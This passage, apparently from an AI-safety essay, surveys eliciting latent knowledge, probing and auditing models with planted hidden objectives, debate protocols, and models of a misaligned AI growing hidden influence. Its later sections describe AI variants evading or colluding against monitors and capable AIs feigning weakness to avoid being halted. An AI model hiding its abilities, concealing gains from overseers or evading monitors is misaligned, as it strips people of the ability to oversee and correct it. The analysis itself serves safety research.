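1. **Accuracy.** They can ask questions whose answers they know. The instrumental policy gives its best estimate here, because that is what scores well, so it does as well as M\*.
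2. **Plausibility.** They can mark down answers that sound wrong. This penalises M\* whenever the truth sounds wrong, and it never penalises a policy that picks the most believable answer.
3. **Consistency.** They can look for answers that contradict each other. M\* passes if its beliefs are consistent, but the instrumental policy can pass too, by choosing a set of answers that fit together.

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help. Let *L(x, y)* be the penalty that training gives to answer *y* on question *x*, with all the checks included. The instrumental policy picks the answer with the smallest penalty, so

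*L(x, instrumental answer) ≤ L(x, honest answer)*

for every question, provided the model can predict the penalty. If trainers score 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 20 of them, M\* loses points on those 20 and the instrumental policy loses none. If the trainers never make a mistake, the two tie.

A weak model may be bad at predicting its trainers, in which case M\* could score better. Christiano thought this advantage would probably disappear by the time models reached human level. The checks therefore work least well on more capable models, which people would most need to question.

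We can't tell from a tie which of the two would come out of training. The instrumental policy may be simpler and easier to learn, because it needs only a rule for swapping one question for another, while M\* needs new machinery to translate what M knows. Christiano was a little more hopeful about using each version of a model to help check the next, slightly more capable one, but he didn't know how to make this work.

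### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this into a research problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a high-tech vault. The AI uses a predictor to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people.

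Some sequences keep the diamond safe, and others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. The videos may look identical. But if a predictor correctly forecasts a video of a fake diamond, its internal calculations presumably contain the information that the diamond is fake. The developers therefore train a "reporter", which has access to those calculations, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

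People can only train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases. A *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words, as M\* would. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that, much like the instrumental policy. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need the reporter. When ARC announced the report, it described the difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

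#### Better training data

The report proposes separating the two reporters by training on better answers. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then says what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates a very careful observer who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

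AI assistants could teach people the physics, but the predictor learned it through training, and turning what it learned into explanations may take more computing than the training did. Christiano and colleagues require a solution to use only slightly more computing than the original AI. This limit also matters for strategy-stealing, because people who use much more computing to get honest answers may fall behind a misaligned AI that doesn't need those answers.

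Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. But this model may not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, in which case people would be able to predict the video very well and still not know how to answer the question.

#### Penalising the wrong reporter

Even if the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers might favour one because of how it works internally. The table lists five proposals from the report and a sixth from ARC's *ELK prize results*.

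| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor is so large that translating it is even more complex |
| Penalise computing time | A simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for every question | That reasoning is easy, and the predictor is huge |
| Penalise use of the predictor's later steps | A simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe becomes clear before what is true |
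| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A translator fits one predictor, and a simulator fits any that produces videos | The simulator gives nonsense answers unless it recognises this particular predictor |
| Penalise inconsistency between situations | A simulator treats each situation separately | The reporter works out which answers will look consistent together |
| Reward varied answers | A translator's answers can change when the video doesn't | The simulator uses the predictor's internal state like dice, to pick among believable answers |

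The third failure is the least obvious. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may still steal it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" at that point.

The rejected proposals might still work in practice, because the report rejects a proposal as soon as someone can describe one coherent case that defeats it, however unlikely. Its authors considered the argument against penalising computing time far from conclusive, and they weren't sure whether the problem had any fundamental difficulty. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case.

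The questions in the report are also simpler than "Will this plan leave people in control?" Its authors hoped that mundane facts would be enough. People could judge a predicted future by whether humans are safe and still have their options open, and leave harder questions to their future selves. This test is close to the idea of flexible influence. If they are right, an honest answer about who holds the keys to a data centre would be very useful, even from an AI that couldn't say what a good future is.

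### Reading knowledge from inside a model

Experiments can at least show whether models hold knowledge that they don't report, and whether people can get it out.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In one set of addition problems, the mistake was to add one to the first digit of the correct answer, so a model given Bob's name would accept 21 + 14 = 45.

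The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether a statement is true. They trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one, where guessing would score 50%. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 53%, and one that had learned the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 87%. The best probe trained on Alice's easiest questions scored 79%, about three quarters of the way from 53% to 87%.

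So the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and people could read much of it without labelling any hard questions. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of the vault story, in which training always produces the wrong reporter. But the result depended on which layer the researchers probed. Probes on a model's middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Two methods that relied on logical consistency instead of correct labels recovered only 54% of the gap.

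The experiment was also a fairly easy test for the probes. Training had rewarded each model for giving Alice true answers, which favored keeping the truth in a usable form. Bob's mistakes followed simple rules and weren't attempts to mislead anyone. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge in three models that nobody had trained to make mistakes. They asked each one about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For every question they collected 1,000 of the model's answers, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. They then defined knowledge as

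*K = share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one ranks higher*

and compared two kinds of ranking. One used only the probabilities a model gave to its words, including the probability of answering "True" when asked whether an answer was right. The other used a probe. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, it usually said BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The best ranking by word probabilities got 5 of 8 pairs right, and the probe got all 8.

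On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best alternative. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 tries. (With a stricter test of how unlikely the model was to produce the answer, this fell to 7.2%.)

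These models had no reason to hide a bus's manufacturer, and they seem to have had trouble retrieving what they knew. The study therefore supports Christiano's claim that models can know more than they say, but not the part of his argument about answers chosen to please trainers. Picking the answer the probe scored highest out of the 1,000 raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, so a probe may add little in practice. All three models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better or worse at saying what they know.

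### Auditing models with planted secrets

A model can also act on knowledge that it denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to tailor its replies to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. The most effective way to reveal such secrets was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, which required no access to the model's internal activity.

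Other researchers have planted whole objectives in models. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this, then had four teams try to find its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only one model and four teams, and nobody can repeat the test with people who already know the answer.

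*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can run the same audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving positive feedback only to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave them 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

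The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was hidden. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI write many varied document openings, which the model then continued outside the usual conversation format.

Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity did less well. One, which pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered success to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to problems they didn't have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads. Pressure to confess can therefore produce the answers an auditor seems to want, a milder form of Christiano's worry.

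The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. Audits of these models succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. When audits succeed this rarely, finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds it 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour from 50% to only 44%. If audits succeeded 58% of the time, the chance would fall to 30%.

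A real audit could be easier than this, because a more capable investigator might do better than Haiku and developers can spend far longer on one important model. It could also be harder. The researchers warn that planting a single behaviour may leave traces that are unusually easy to find, and auditors would also have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

Two other methods try to improve on this. *MechELK* (2026) locates knowledge inside a model, tests whether it is genuine, and then elicits it. It reports success in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's internal states. Changing where the report comes from does not by itself ensure that either method produces a translator rather than a simulator. If people can train the persona only on cases they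 understand, it too could learn to say what they would believe.

Auditors can also read a model's written reasoning, as investigators did after the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI said in September 2026 that in its model GPT-6 Astra, this reasoning had become less informative to monitors.

### Checking claims through debate

Debate is a way to test an AI's answer without reading its internal activity. Two AIs argue about a claim too complicated for a person to judge, and narrow the dispute until a person can settle it. If they disagree about whether a large piece of software works, for instance, the dispute may come down to which version of a library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

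A dishonest debater can sometimes prevent this by splitting the claim so that nobody can find the mistake. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can use a quick mathematical test to learn that the number isn't prime. But finding a factor would take far too much computing, so the honest debater can't say which of the ten claims is false.

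Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of the claims to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
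4. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points by correctly saying which way a probability is wrong. In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake again in the next round, the estimate is off by at most one percentage point. The prover gains very little, so hiding the mistake no longer wins the debate.

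Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, without vastly more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if it has the correct answers to its own smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, when each smaller claim has a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most *ρ × ε* of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has *ρ* = 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument with 50 steps that must all be correct has *ρ* = 50.

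The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it has no way to separate them from false ones. This is a sensible safety rule, but people would have to give up any good plan that the AI could defend only with an unstable argument, while a misaligned AI could carry out a plan that is just as hard to defend without having to justify it.

Training may also have to detect a very small advantage for the honest prover. The honest prover's guaranteed average score is 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096 on a scale from −1 to 1.

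All this is mathematics, not an experiment, and the 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. But unlike the experiments with planted secrets, this method could let developers tell that training had failed without knowing the right answers themselves. If the AIs can't find stable arguments that they know to be correct, the prover's average score falls below a known threshold.

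This still depends on people judging the final claims correctly. Some knowledge, such as an AI's intuition about which suppliers will matter, may never break down into claims people can judge. Christiano and colleagues thought that even if debate worked as intended, it wouldn't solve the vault problem, because explaining what a predictor knows could take far more computing than training it.

### Tests with known answers

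In all the experiments above, somebody knew the right answer. Mallen and colleagues explain that researchers can't measure progress on questions experts struggle with, because they would have nothing to compare the results with. Even the figure from *MechELK* requires someone to know that the model's original answer was wrong.

A direct translator and a simulator of well-informed people give the same answers to every question that well-informed people can answer. Both would score 100% on a test made up of such questions, no matter how many it included. Such a test can show that a method fails, but a perfect score can't show which of the two reporters the method produced.

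Researchers can partly test a method for getting a model to report what it knows by withholding some knowledge from the people who use the method. In an approach called sandwiching, people who know less than the model try to get correct answers from it, and experts who know more than the model then mark the results. If the method passes, the model isn't just repeating what the less informed people believe, but it might still be repeating what the experts believe, like the reporter that imitated a very careful observer of the vault.

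Checking an AI's answers later has a similar weakness. People could ask an AI which supplier will fail next year, then check its answer a year later. This would measure how well it forecasts, but a model that expects to be checked has a strong reason to answer honestly. Its record would be weaker evidence of how honestly it answers questions that it expects nobody ever to check.

An imperfect method can still help if its mistakes are different from the ones people already make, as Mallen and colleagues point out. Take the earlier example in which people choose among 1,000 plans and their ratings have a correlation of *r* = 0.5 with what the plans are worth. Suppose a probe provides a second rating that is no better, but whose errors have nothing to do with theirs. The correlation for the average of the two ratings is

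*r × √(2 / (1 + r²)) = 0.63*

and the plan people choose is now about 2.0 standard deviations better than average, up from 1.6. If the probe has learned to predict what people will believe, its errors are the same as theirs, and the second rating adds nothing.

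## Calculating long-run shares of influence

A one-time loss and a yearly loss can start out equally small but affect the 99% very differently. To forecast people's share, we need to know whether a hidden advantage gives the misaligned AI a bigger stake or makes its stake grow faster. Except for results credited to a named work, the calculations here are simple arithmetic with invented numbers. They show how an advantage changes shares, but not how large the advantage will be.

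### One-time advantages and growth gaps

In Christiano's example of a one-time advantage, the misaligned AI invests all of its 1% in long-run influence and people invest only a tenth of their 99%. The AI has 1 unit against 9.9, so its share is

*1 / (1 + 9.9) = 9.2%*

If both investments then grow equally fast, the share stays at 9.2%.

A growth gap keeps working. Let *g* be the AI's yearly growth rate minus people's. Then, after *t* years,

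*AI's influence / people's influence = (1/99) × e^(gt)*

however fast the total is growing. The AI holds half of everything when this ratio reaches one, which takes ln(99)/*g* years, or about 4.6/*g*.

| Growth gap | AI's share after 10 years | AI's share after 50 years | Years until the AI has half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 1.2% | 2.7% | 230 |
| 5 points a year | 1.6% | 11% | 92 |
| 20 points a year | 7% | 99.6% | 23 |

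People may see little sign of trouble for a long time. With a gap of 5 points, they still hold 89% after 50 years, but only 42 years later the AI holds half. If people close a 20-point gap after 10 years, the AI is left with about 7%, less than it got from the one-time advantage. How long a gap lasts matters as much as its size because the formula depends only on their product, *gt*.

The two kinds of advantage can also combine. A one-time advantage that raises an AI's starting share from 1% to 9.2% halves the time it needs to reach 50%, to 2.3/*g* years.

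One-time losses and growth gaps are easy to confuse. If people spend nine tenths of their wealth once and then invest as hard as the AI does, they take a one-time loss. If they spend 3% of their wealth every year while the AI spends nothing, their wealth grows 3 percentage points a year more slowly than the AI's, and the AI's share reaches half in about 150 years. Christiano's view that the AI's greater interest in the long run doesn't change the basic dynamics therefore depends on people's extra spending eventually ending.

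### From hidden channels to a growth gap

If a misaligned AI places a fraction *f* of its wealth in channels that people can't use, and those channels return *e* more per year than anything people can find, the gap is

*g = f × e*

If an AI earns an extra 25 percentage points on a fifth of its wealth, its overall return is 5 percentage points higher than people's. If people can earn some of that extra return themselves, only the part they can't earn adds to the gap.

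A misaligned AI could earn an extra return by choosing better plans. In the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 plans, people got a plan about 1.6 standard deviations worse than the AI's. Suppose each standard deviation adds 5 percentage points to yearly return, and a quarter of all wealth depends on plans like these. The gap in returns is then 0.25 × 1.6 × 5 = 2 points, and the AI needs 230 years to reach a half share. If people add the independent second rating from the same example, the difference between the plans shrinks to 1.2 standard deviations and the gap in returns to 1.5 points, so the AI needs about 300 years.

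So partial success at getting AIs to report what they know would delay the decline in humans' share of influence, but it wouldn't keep that share at 99% indefinitely. I don't know of any measurement of *f* or *e* for real hidden channels. METR's comparison of test scores with maintainers' judgements can't be converted into a yearly return.

### Markets that reward accurate beliefs

Economists have studied differences in growth that come purely from one side having better beliefs. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) examines who survives in a market, meaning whose consumption doesn't fall towards zero in the long run. In Pareto-optimal allocations, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, survival depends only on how accurate people's beliefs are and how patient they are, not on their attitudes to risk.

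Markets produce such allocations when they are complete, meaning that people can trade contracts on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006) work through a simple case in *The Market Organism*, a companion draft. Each period, the world turns out to be in state A or state B, and traders buy contracts that pay out in one of the two states. The traders have logarithmic utility, so each consumes a fixed fraction of their wealth and invests the rest in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who thinks A has a 70% chance puts 70% of their investment on A.

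Whenever A or B happens, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome. This is also how Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses, so wealth moves towards the trader with the better theory just as a rational observer's confidence would.

Suppose A's true chance is 0.9. The misaligned AI knows this and people believe the odds are even. When A happens, the AI's wealth relative to people's goes up by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. When B happens, it falls by a factor of five. The average change in the logarithm is

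*0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) = 0.37 per period*

and ln(99)/0.37 is a little over 12. Typically, then, the AI goes from 1% to half in about 12 periods, without breaking a rule or hiding a transaction.

This is an extreme error. If A's true chance were 0.52, people who believed in even odds would lose only 0.0008 per period, and the AI would need about 5,700 periods. That is about 5,700 years if the two sides settle one such bet a year, but only 16 years if they settle one a day. A small informational advantage can therefore matter a lot in activities where an AI acts often, such as trading, and very little where it acts rarely.

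#### Patience and learning

Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy into a survival index:

*survival index = ln(β) − I*

β is the trader's discount factor, which is closer to one the more patient they are. I measures how far their beliefs are from the truth, and is 0.37 for the people who thought 0.9 was 0.5. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. In the example with logarithmic utility, the growth gap is simply the difference between two traders' indices, so a patient trader can outlast a better-informed one who spends too much. But people can't count on this against an AI that is both better informed and more patient.

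People can also learn, unlike in the example with fixed beliefs. Suppose they start out treating every probability of A as equally likely and update on what they see using Bayes' rule. If A happens in 90 of the first 100 periods, an AI that knew the true probability all along ends up with only about 12% of the wealth, whereas it would have almost all of it if people never learned. Its lead over people who learn keeps growing, but more and more slowly. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* proves a theorem consistent with this: markets select for people who learn in this way from priors that include the truth, and then among those learners by how many possibilities they started with.

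Learning helps only if people see how the bets turned out. In a market for contracts on A and B, the outcome has to become known, because otherwise nobody could pay the winners. When influence is hidden, people often never learn the outcome. For example, a company may never find out what an ally thought of it, and nobody can write a contract that pays out if a change to some training data makes a later AI system less loyal.

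#### When markets are incomplete

A world with many facts like these has incomplete markets, and Blume and Easley show that the selection result can then fail. Attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and the best-informed trader may not win.

If there's no contract on a fact, an AI that knows it can't take people's money by betting against them. But it might still use the fact in its own business, where people can neither bet against it nor learn from a market price. The theorem is a good reason to take informational advantages seriously, but it can't be used to calculate what a hidden one is worth.

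Complete markets also let traders sell all their future income in advance. This is why traders with bad beliefs vanish in *The Market Organism*, even though every trader receives new income in every period, forever. If half of all resources could not be sold or lost, people would keep at least 49.5% of the total (their 99% of that half), however badly they bet with the rest.

The result also assumes that total resources stay below some limit. Blume and Easley say the result still holds if the limit rises slowly, but may fail if it rises quickly. In a fast-growing economy, a group's share can fall towards zero while the amount it owns keeps increasing. People who wanted only a comfortable life might not mind, but the 99% figure refers to shares, not amounts.

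### Selection among AI variants

The analysis so far treats the misaligned AI as a single competitor. In practice, developers copy, modify and retire AI systems all the time, and some variants spread more than others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this process.

In the model, variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to humans, and a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q*, and a detected variant loses a fraction *s* of its resources as a sanction. Mohseni counts anything from confiscation to customers leaving as a sanction.

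The aligned variant keeps 1 − *x* and the misaligned one keeps 1 − *sq* on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread when

*s × q < x*

If aligned variants leave 10% to humans and a detected variant loses half of what it has, monitors must catch misaligned variants more than 20% of the time to keep them from gaining share. With detection at 10%, misaligned variants keep 95% and aligned ones keep 90%. If a variant that kept everything would grow at a rate of 100% a year, misaligned variants grow 5 percentage points faster than aligned ones, and their share of influence rises from 1% to 50% in 92 years. At a rate of 400% a year, this takes 23 years.

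#### When the monitors come from the same population

Developers may well use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Mohseni supposes that only aligned monitors report misaligned variants. If *z* is the fraction of variants that are misaligned, detection falls to *q₀*(1 − *z*), where *q₀* is the rate when all monitors are aligned. This creates a tipping point at

*z = 1 − x / (s × q₀)*

Below it, misaligned variants die out. Above it, they take over, because each new one makes the rest harder to catch. With *x* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5:

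| Detection rate when all monitors are aligned | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 80% | 75% misaligned |
| 30% | 33% misaligned |
| 15% | None: misaligned variants spread from any starting share |

At 30% detection, a population with 1% misaligned variants looks safe, even if a one-time advantage raises that share to 9%. But if detection falls to 21%, the tipping point drops to about 5%, so the population would recover from 1% but not from 9%. In this model, a one-time advantage can have permanent effects even though it creates no growth gap by itself.

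Nobody knows *q* for real systems, because it depends on the cases that people missed altogether.

#### Does helping people really slow an AI down?

I think the model's weakest assumption, when applied to strategy-stealing, is that whatever aligned variants leave to humans stops contributing to growth. In Christiano's case, an aligned AI makes money for its users, who can reinvest it in aligned AI, so only what they consume is lost. If they reinvest half of what they receive, the effective *x* in the example is 0.05, and 10% detection is enough to hold misaligned variants in check. If they reinvest all of it, misaligned variants have no advantage of this kind.

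Alignment could have other disadvantages, though. Aligned variants might spend time explaining themselves, turn down plans they can't justify, or give up profitable deals that harm outsiders. In the formula, *x* can stand for anything that slows their growth. People need to know how large these disadvantages are after accounting for their own reinvestment, but they can't work that out from the model.

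Mohseni has a related result for several AIs that all care about humans to different degrees. Each would rather another AI gave to humans, so those that care most give first and grow more slowly. If even one AI with some resources cares too little, humans' share eventually falls to or below the level that leaves them as well off as they were before AI. A single very well aligned AI can't prevent this. Here too, the gifts don't return to the givers as investment.

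#### Capable AIs may hide what they can do

Detection could also get worse as AIs improve. Mohseni considers an AI that may or may not be highly capable, and may or may not be aligned. People test it and then decide whether to halt it. They can't tell whether it is aligned, so they would halt it if they knew it was highly capable. A highly capable AI can pretend to be weak, at some loss to itself, but the test may detect this.

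Let *V* be the value to the AI of being allowed to continue, and *η* the chance that the test catches it. Hiding pays if it costs less than (1 − *η*)*V*. If *V* is 10 and the test catches 60% of those that hide, any AI that can hide for less than 4 will do so. The argument goes like this:

1. If people halted AIs that looked weak, nobody would gain by pretending, so the AIs that looked weak would really be weak, and people would have no reason to halt them. People therefore let weak-looking AIs continue.
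2. If people let capable-looking AIs continue, every capable AI would be open about it, and people would then prefer to halt them. So people halt capable-looking AIs.
3. Since looking weak is safe and looking capable isn't, every capable AI hides, whether or not it is aligned.

Highly capable AIs must also be rare enough that people are still willing to trust a weak result, but they don't have to be very rare. If people gain as much from continuing with a weak AI as they lose on average from continuing with a capable one, and the test catches half of the capable AIs that hide their abilities, capable AIs can make up as much as two thirds of all AIs.

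Mohseni concludes that hiding is not evidence of misalignment. In the model, an aligned AI also has reasons to hide its abilities. It knows it is aligned, so it can expect people to benefit if they don't halt it, and it also values continuing for its own sake. An AI aligned in Christiano's sense wouldn't hide its abilities from its users, so under that definition hiding would be strong evidence of misalignment. Mohseni's conclusion holds for AIs that care about human welfare without being committed to honesty. As Mohseni notes, researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on tests of their abilities, though this doesn't show that they do so for the reasons Mohseni describes.

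#### How fast selection works

To see how these effects combine, Mohseni simulated a population of AI variants with different degrees of alignment. At the start, 1% didn't care about humans at all and 80% were almost perfectly aligned. Detected variants lost half their resources, and detection got worse as the AI became more capable.

The simulation runs along a path from 0 to 1 that represents increasing capability, not calendar time. With a fixed mix of variants, the average human's welfare falls below its pre-AI level at 0.75. With slow, medium and fast selection, this happens at 0.68, 0.49 and 0.29 respectively. It happens earlier still without sanctions, and later if detection stays equally good throughout.

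The order of these results is more informative than the numbers, because Mohseni chose how quickly detection would decline and how strongly the variants would compete. (Mohseni used Anthropic's Claude to help with the mathematics and the writing. The proof behind the tipping point is only a few lines long and easy to check by hand.)

### How bad a small share would be

People with a small share of all resources might still be better off than they are today, so Mohseni also asks how large a share they need. One version of the model measures human welfare as *1 − e^(−kx)*, where *x* is now people's share of all resources and *k* is how productive AI has made those resources in human hands. Before AI, *x* and *k* are both 1, so to be just as well off afterwards, people need a share of 1/*k*. They need a third of all resources if AI makes resources three times as productive, and 1% if it makes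 them a hundred times as productive.

Whether people would get even that depends on how much the AI needs their cooperation. If an AI that doesn't care about humans can achieve a fraction *θ* of its full output without them, their cooperation adds only the remaining 1 − *θ*, so the AI will never offer them a larger share. If *θ* is 80%, people get at most 20%. This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Competition between AIs can push people's share up to the limit but not past it. People could raise the limit if they were able to inflict losses on the AI, but Mohseni expects those losses to become small compared with what a very capable AI can produce.

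Once the AI doesn't need people and has nothing to fear from them, what happens to them depends on how much it cares about them. Mohseni finds that the AI may have to be almost perfectly aligned, but this assumes that AIs' goals are insatiable, so that more capable AIs always have ever more valuable uses for extra resources. In a search over 16,384 combinations of assumptions, near-perfect alignment (or better) was necessary in 42% of cases with this premise and in none without it. Mohseni warns that such figures reflect the chosen ranges and are not probabilities.

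These bargaining results apply when the two sides divide everything according to their power. In the 1%/99% case, people already own 99%, and as long as their ownership is secure, the AI has no say in how they use it. The model becomes relevant if property rights stop protecting people, or if slower growth has already left them with very little.

### Decisions that depend on thresholds

Holding 10% more wealth gives you about 10% more of what you want, but not all influence is proportional in this way. In a vote, going from 49% to 51% can change the outcome. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes influence in these terms, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

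Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AIs hold two seats, one of the ten is entirely human and none is entirely AI. If AIs gain a third seat, one is entirely AI and none is entirely human. The AIs' share of the seats rises from 40% to 60%, but if they vote together, they go from needing a human vote for any decision to deciding everything.

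Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways people could lose control. AI could replace them as decision-makers, join the groups that decide, or control which options people see, as in the earlier example of the missing supplier. In the last case, people could still hold all five committee seats, and someone who calculated shares by counting seats would put the AI's influence at zero.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Boudreaux told RAND that this state could be irreversible because the AIs in control might not give power back, people might have lost the skills they would need, and removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly.

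This model has no growth rate, so it can't be used to predict when any of this would happen. It does show why half may be the wrong share to watch. If important decisions need a two-thirds majority, a misaligned AI can block them once it holds a third of the votes. With a growth gap of 5 percentage points and votes in proportion to wealth, it would reach a third in 78 years and half in 92.

### What could slow or stop a growth gap

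#### Limited room

Nothing grows exponentially forever, but a limit on resources isn't enough to protect people. In Blume and Easley's model, total wealth is limited, and those with worse beliefs still lose all of theirs because wealth keeps changing hands.

Limits on the hidden channel itself help more. Suppose again that the AI keeps a fifth of its wealth in channels that return an extra 25 points, but these channels have room for only 2% of all influence. The AI fills them after 48 years, when its own share reaches 10%. Its extra profits then stay about the same size while its wealth grows, so the gap in returns has fallen to 1 point by the time it holds half of all influence. It reaches half after about 166 years instead of 92. Knowing which small suppliers will become important may be a channel that fills up like this, but influence over how later AI systems are trained might not be,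 since the number of such systems can keep growing.

#### Hidden gains that become visible

A misaligned AI will probably want to turn some of its hidden gains into money, computers or other things it can use openly. To keep only a fifth of its wealth hidden, the AI in the example has to move 4% of its total wealth into the open every year. People might not know where the money came from, but they could see the AI's visible wealth growing 5 percentage points a year faster than their own.

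They would still have to distinguish this from luck. Suppose the difference between the two sides' growth rates varies randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of 15 points. People might become suspicious once the average difference is twice its standard error, which takes

*(2 × 15 / g)² years*

with *g* in points. A 20-point gap stands out after a little over two years, when the AI has only 1.6%. A 5-point gap takes 36 years, and the AI has 6% by then. A 2-point gap takes 225 years, and by that time the AI has almost half. Small gaps are slower, but they get much further before anyone can be confident that they exist.

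The AI could also leave all its gains in the hidden channels. After 20 years, its visible wealth would then be 0.8% of what people can see, and its true share would be about 24%. This is possible only if the hidden channels can hold nearly a quarter of all influence, which is easier to imagine as influence over people's opinions or other AI systems than as money in secret accounts.

#### Taxes on savers

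To tax savers, as Christiano suggested, people wouldn't need to know who was misaligned. Imagine a yearly tax on everyone's wealth at the same rate, with 99% of the revenue paid to people and 1% to the AI. With a growth gap of 5 points, the AI's share eventually settles at a level that depends on the tax:

| Yearly tax on wealth | Where the AI's share settles |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 100% |
| 2.5% | 51% |
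| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% |

So a tax at least as large as the gap can turn a growing advantage back into a limited one. But people can tax only the wealth they can find. If half of the AI's wealth is hidden and all of people's wealth is visible, the 5% tax leaves the AI with 51% instead of 10%.

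## Choosing between copying, stopping, revealing and delegating

Every response to hidden influence depends on what people know. A tax, for example, can reach only the wealth that people can find. People can also copy the methods a misaligned AI uses to gain influence, stop the AI, reveal more of what AI systems are doing, or delegate decisions to an aligned AI that knows things they can't check.

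### Copying

Copying, which includes having an aligned AI search for equally good methods, works well for gaining money and computing power, because people can see what their AI gains and reward it. Copying also doesn't require identifying misaligned AIs or forcing anyone to do anything.

Imitation can come too late, though. One commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Weak players sometimes mirror a stronger opponent, but they are always a move behind and lose. An AI that searches for its own strategy avoids this problem but still has to find that strategy in time.

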